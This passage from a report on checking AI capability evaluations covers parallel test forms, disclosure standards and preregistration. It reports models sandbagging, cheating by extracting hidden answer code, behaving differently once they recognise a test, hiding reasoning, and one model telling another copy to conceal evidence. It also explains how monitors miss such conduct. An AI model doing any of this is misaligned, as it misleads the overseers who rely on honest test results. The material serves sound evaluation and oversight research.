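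Chance limits what this comparison can detect. If the model solves 60 of the 400 tasks and the evaluator splits them at random without sorting them first, the scores on the two forms will differ by up to about 14 tasks in 95% of splits. So a developer could shift its form A score by several tasks without producing a suspicious gap. Sorting the tasks first makes the forms more alike, and so does trying them on older models that cannot have seen either one. If those models also do worse on form B, form B is probably just harder.

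Rotating tasks is a compromise between using a new test each round and keeping the same one. The evaluator could replace 50 of its 200 tasks in each round and publish the 50 it retires. The other 150 would allow comparison with the previous round's scores, and outsiders could inspect the retired tasks for mistakes. But each task would stay in use for four rounds, and the evaluator would have to protect it from leaks throughout.

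### What developers disclose

Reed and colleagues compared the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, eight of them in full. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion.

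No test came close to meeting all the criteria that applied to it. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria, the one in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the one in the Gemini report 5 of 19. The reports did not include full elicitation details, so an outsider could not have repeated any of these tests exactly from the report alone.

The comparison has limits. All three researchers helped to write STREAM, and the developers couldn't have followed it because it came out after their reports. The grading also required judgement, although the companies could dispute it. The reports came from only three companies and were unusually detailed for their time. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. They suggest that an independent third party check any details too sensitive to publish and publicly confirm that the developer followed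 good practice.

Common rules are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge" in its call for comments on a draft guide. OpenAI's 2026 guidance asks outside evaluators to report the claim, the task content, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. This covers much of what a re-run needs, but the closing list doesn't mention the machine limits that changed Anthropic's score. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own agent software. That guards against weak elicitation, but evaluators should be free to use other tools because OpenAI has a stake in the result.

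Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose stricter rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim, say exactly which system they had tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to one of three tiers:

- **Public:** the authors release enough for anyone to re-run the test, and the claim can carry its full weight.
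- **Controlled:** a confidential panel examines material too risky to publish, and the claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** not even a panel can see the material. The authors may mention the result as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

In the 200-task case, the developer could probably use the controlled tier. If it refused to show the tasks even to a panel, it could still report its result of 24 out of 200, but could not cite it as a reason to release the model. Most current arrangements have no such penalty for refusing.

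However, reviewers in the controlled tier would rarely re-run an evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among five to seven reviewers. In that time, reviewers could examine the method but could hardly repeat a large agent test. The rules would also apply only to conference papers, while developers often publish the claims that support a model's release in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but they can release a model without peer review.

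### When repeating the experiment costs too much

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments.

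METR (2025) was one of the reviewers. OpenAI first gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, another model given the same kind of training. METR could therefore suggest changes before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. But OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

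METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. In one, it asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The test mattered because OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and re-ran all the models.

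OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight in its own table, including five of the six urgent ones. But a review of methods can't replace a re-run. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a review can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to state clearly what results would put a model in its "High" risk category. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI could have published a timestamped hash of its thresholds before the experiments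 and shown METR the thresholds afterwards.

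## Detecting results gamed by developers or by models

Suppose the developer and the evaluator have followed every step so far, and the model solves about 24 of the 200 tasks each time anyone runs the test. The score may still understate what the model can do, and each possible cause needs a different check. The developer may have trained the model to fail such tasks or given it poor tools, or the model may perform worse whenever its input looks like a test.

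| Form of gaming | Who brings it about | Effect on a capability score | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | Developer | Usually raises it; lowers it if the training teaches the model to fail them | A sealed parallel form |
| Testing a different model from the released one | Developer | Either | Comparing fingerprints of the two weights files |
| Weak elicitation | Developer or evaluator | Lowers it | Better tools, a larger budget, fine-tuning |
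| Exploiting the scorer | Model | Raises it | Reading the transcripts |
| Acting differently in a recognised test | Model | Either | Changing the cues that reveal the test |
| Sandbagging | Developer or model | Lowers it | Fine-tuning on correct solutions |

Some of these problems also arise by accident. In November 2025, while METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI named a final version and then warned a day later that a bug might have affected it. METR collected its main results after that warning and estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Preliminary runs with OpenAI's Codex software gave an estimate of less than an hour. The task sets weren't identical, but a developer that reported only the Codex figure would have made its model look much weaker.

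Models can also come across leaked answers during a test. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises Anthropic's account of a web-research benchmark with 1,266 problems. In 11 cases the answers came from leaked benchmark material, mostly ordinary papers and blog posts. But in two of these cases, the model first inferred that it might be in a test and then identified which test it was.

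### Why a commitment doesn't bind the model

A commitment works on organisations because they have something to lose. If a developer alters a sealed claim, the hash check fails and the claim may be void under the agreement. The model being evaluated is not a party to that agreement, and if it promised to do its best, the evaluator would have to test that promise like any other output.

A model can behave differently in tests than in real use even if its developer has committed to a hash of its weights. The hash prevents anyone from substituting another model, but the evaluator still measures the model on test inputs, while the safety claim is about real use. If the model responds to features that distinguish the two, such as unusually tidy instructions, it could solve 12% of the test tasks and 30% of equally hard tasks in real use. Running the test in a secure enclave would confirm that the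 right model produced the 12% result, but not that the result holds in real use.

### 24 disclosed tasks and 48 sealed ones

A parallel form can detect gaming that depends on particular test items. Suppose the evaluator gives the developer one form of 200 tasks, seals the other, and later runs the same model on both with the same settings. The model solves 24 of the disclosed tasks (12%) and 48 of the sealed ones (24%). That is 72 of 400 in total, or 18%, so

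z = (0.24 − 0.12) / √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 3.12

If the model's true rate were the same on both forms, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 5 to 19 percentage points.

In this invented example, a model does worse on the disclosed tasks than on the sealed ones. Memorising leaked solutions would have improved its performance on the disclosed tasks. The gap could mean that someone trained the model to refuse or fail those tasks, or that the sealed tasks are easier. To test the second explanation, the evaluator runs both sets on three older models whose training ended before anyone wrote the tasks.

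| Model | Disclosed tasks solved | Sealed tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 14 | 17 |
| Older model 2 | 19 | 18 |
| Older model 3 | 22 | 26 |
| Developer's model | 24 | 48 |

The three older models solve 55 of 600 disclosed tasks and 61 of 600 sealed ones, a gap of one percentage point. Subtracting this from the new model's gap leaves 11 points. Because the older models attempted the same tasks, their results are not independent, and it is safer to give them no more weight together than a single model. Even then, chance would produce a remaining gap of 11 points or more only about 2% of the time.

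Older models are usually weaker, so their scores can't show whether the sealed form has more tasks that only a strong model could solve. A recent model from another company would be a better comparison if it has seen neither form. Randomly splitting the tasks between the forms, as described earlier, also makes unequal difficulty a less likely explanation.

A real gap doesn't prove that the developer cheated. Its ordinary safety training may have used logged prompts that included the disclosed tasks, and taught the model to refuse them. Counting refusals on each form would help detect this. Whatever the cause, the result undermines the developer's claim of less than 15%, because 48 is well above 29, the highest count consistent with that claim. If the preregistration makes the sealed form decisive, the evaluator doesn't have to prove intent.

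The comparison misses anything that lowers both scores equally. Suppose the model could solve 60 tasks on each form but deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test. It might score 24 on both, so the comparison would show no gap. The same could happen if the developer had trained the model to fail the whole class of tasks, or if poor tools limited both runs. The older models' scores would only show that the two forms are equally hard.

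### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not get a reliable score. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

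The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Discarding the runs may also bias the result, because a model probably doesn't cheat on a random selection of tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Without the cheating runs, it had no data on several of the informative long tasks. The remaining runs established so little that the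 upper limit of its estimate was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It adds that the prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

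Cheating has less effect when it is rare. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, which didn't affect METR's conclusions.

In the 200-task case, suppose the model solves 22 tasks honestly and cheats on another 14. Its score is 11% if cheating counts as failure, 11.8% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 18% if cheating counts as success. The claim that the model scores below 15% holds under the first two rules and fails under the third. Under the preregistration described earlier, the evaluator closes each loophole, repeats the task, and counts a second cheating attempt as solved. This rule is strict, but it suits a claim that the model lacks an ability, because the dangerous mistake there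 is to underestimate the model.

A preregistration should require reporting the score under each reasonable rule, not just one fixed rule, and state how far the scores can differ before the test is inconclusive. METR already had a standard rule, but if it had reported only the resulting 11.3 hours, readers would not have known how much that figure depended on the rule. The preregistration should also name who decides which runs are cheating. In the Codex-Max test, accepting the monitor's flags without review would have almost doubled the number of runs counted as cheating.

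### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated an evaluation.

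The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript is rated higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found awareness scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 on agent tasks. The two benchmarks used different transcripts and questions, so the figures don't show how fast awareness is growing. Li and colleagues also found that such choices can distort comparisons between models. Asking every model the same fixed set of questions lowered measured awareness by up to 0.08. In a separate experiment, six models judged their own and each other's real-use transcripts. Which model wrote a transcript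 explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

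Researchers can check whether a model distinguishes tests from real use by examining its internal activity instead of asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, to separate test prompts from real-use prompts. In all six models examined, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, but not that the information changes their answers.

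### Whether recognition changes the result

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change what the model learns about the test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined its o3 model at different stages of training. In one version of a scenario, the model learns that it is in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below that threshold will block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

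In this first version, the share of samples in which the model misbehaved rose from 1.7% late in capability training to 10.8% in the released o3. The incentive is explicit in the scenario, so the rate in an ordinary test could be much lower. But the model responded to the incentive without being assigned a goal.

Ivanov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, quotes testers who planted false labels in GPT-5's tasks. The model was more likely to refuse when a label marked the task as a dangerous cyber evaluation or listed refusal as the desired behaviour, and it rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final answer. If an evaluator counted those refusals as inability, the model would look less capable than it is.

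Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found weaker evidence of the same kind. It ran GPT-5 on more than 4,600 samples and found deceptive actions in about 4%, versus 8% for o3. GPT-5 was less likely to reason about being in a test when it acted covertly than in other samples. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls this correlational evidence that the model partly adapts its behaviour to whether it thinks it is in a test.

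Models can also be wrong about what a test measures. Forkast describes an Apollo sandbagging test, apparently of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model guessed completely wrong in roughly 70% of the samples where it tried to game the test. A mistaken guess could move the score in either direction, so an evaluator can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed amount to its score.

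### A blind trial of sandbagging detection

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could find models that were hiding their abilities, or "sandbagging". A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one of its tests when the prompt contained a password, which proved that it still had the ability. The blue team of evaluators knew neither the password nor which models were sandbagging.

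In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging, partly because the red team had given some models harmless but odd habits. In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same number it would have got right by accusing all five.

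Training was more useful for recovering hidden ability than for identifying which models had hidden it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. In the 200-task case, the evaluator may not need to know why the score improved. If the model solves 24 tasks before fine-tuning on one solved example and 48 afterwards, the developer can't use the lower score as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

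Taylor and colleagues caution that models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Their tests had clear right answers. They could not estimate a detection rate because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a trial round. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to a model starting to sandbag without such training.

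### When a re-run repeats the distortion

Repeating a result shows that the score is stable under the same conditions, not that it's accurate. If a model would solve 60 of the 200 tasks in real use but solves about 24 whenever it recognises a test, ten more runs will give a precise estimate of the wrong rate. Agreement between the developer's and the evaluator's results doesn't show accuracy either, because the model could recognise both sets of runs as tests. Ivanov reports that Apollo cited evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

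A re-run is more informative if it changes something that could be causing the distortion. The evaluator could run all 200 tasks once with a notice that a high score will delay release, once with a notice that a low score will, and once with no notice. If the model solves far fewer tasks under the first notice, the evaluator has evidence of sandbagging. The preregistration should fix the wording of the notices and how large a difference counts as evidence. Similar scores would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may respond to some other cue.

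Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores next to benchmark results, and warn that any safety case based on a recognisable test must allow for the model behaving differently in real use. For the 200 tasks, the evaluator could show the model transcripts from both the test and ordinary cyber work and ask it which are which. If the model can't tell them apart even when asked, it is less likely that it scored low because it recognised the test.

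### Evidence to request before testing

Because scores alone can't settle these questions, the evaluator and developer should agree beforehand on what other evidence the developer will provide. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's system card summarises three assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on and gives examples of the company's answers.

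| What METR needed to assume | OpenAI's answers, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model an incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the ability to sandbag or sabotage research | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
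| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance |

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR added questions about whether the model had easy opportunities to sabotage safety work at OpenAI, and about the assumptions behind METR's forecast. METR did not independently verify the answers and assumed they were true for its assessment.

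A developer's honest assurance can be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer about pressure on the chain of thought may have been, or too narrow. During one stretch of o3's capability training, OpenAI was not training the model on alignment tests, yet the share of these tests in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. So a developer could truthfully deny having trained for evaluation awareness and still have a model that acquired it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes examining whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

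The developer can answer most of the checklist and seal its answers before the test. It can't say in advance whether it knows of evidence that contradicts the result, but it can seal the score it expects. If the developer predicted 45 solved tasks and the evaluator finds 24, the gap is a reason to check for weak elicitation or sandbagging.

**Reasoning traces** can show that a model considered underperforming or cheating. An automatic monitor checked 789 of METR's GPT-5 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But METR's staff read some of the traces and found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, partly with a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial sandbagging examples in an earlier trial. If a model reasoned about sandbagging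 in 2% of its runs, a monitor with that detection rate would have about a 28% chance of finding nothing in 81 transcripts.

A model may also stop writing down its reasoning about oversight and grading. In one o3 scenario, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had become better aligned or had only stopped writing this reasoning down. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought to keep it informative. An evaluator should ask whether the developer followed such a policy for the model under test.

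Access to reasoning traces can also expose the evaluator's tasks to the developer. The versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that gave METR access to reasoning traces did not have zero data retention, a rule that the developer won't store prompts or outputs. An evaluator could use the version with traces for tasks it plans to retire and run its secret tasks on a version with zero data retention, as long as it confirms that both run the same model.

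Internal access lets an evaluator apply probes, fine-tune the model, or talk to the people who trained it. Outsiders usually can't probe a closed model through an ordinary API. Probes also need careful calibration. In the sandbagging trial, they flagged one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged honest ones. Fine-tuning gives more useful results, but if the developer runs the training, the evaluator must reveal some solved tasks.

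**Records from real use** can contradict a test result, for example with a verified log of the model exploiting a networked computer. They can also show whether the model thinks about tests when it isn't being tested. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from its Codex agents, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable because they were measured on different models and in different units, and both leave out any reasoning that the models did not write down.

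These records exist only after people have used the model, and the developer decides what to log and share. The developer's monitoring may also fail. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR's list of updates also includes a warning that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

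OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. If future models show much less of it, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot check whether they have, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
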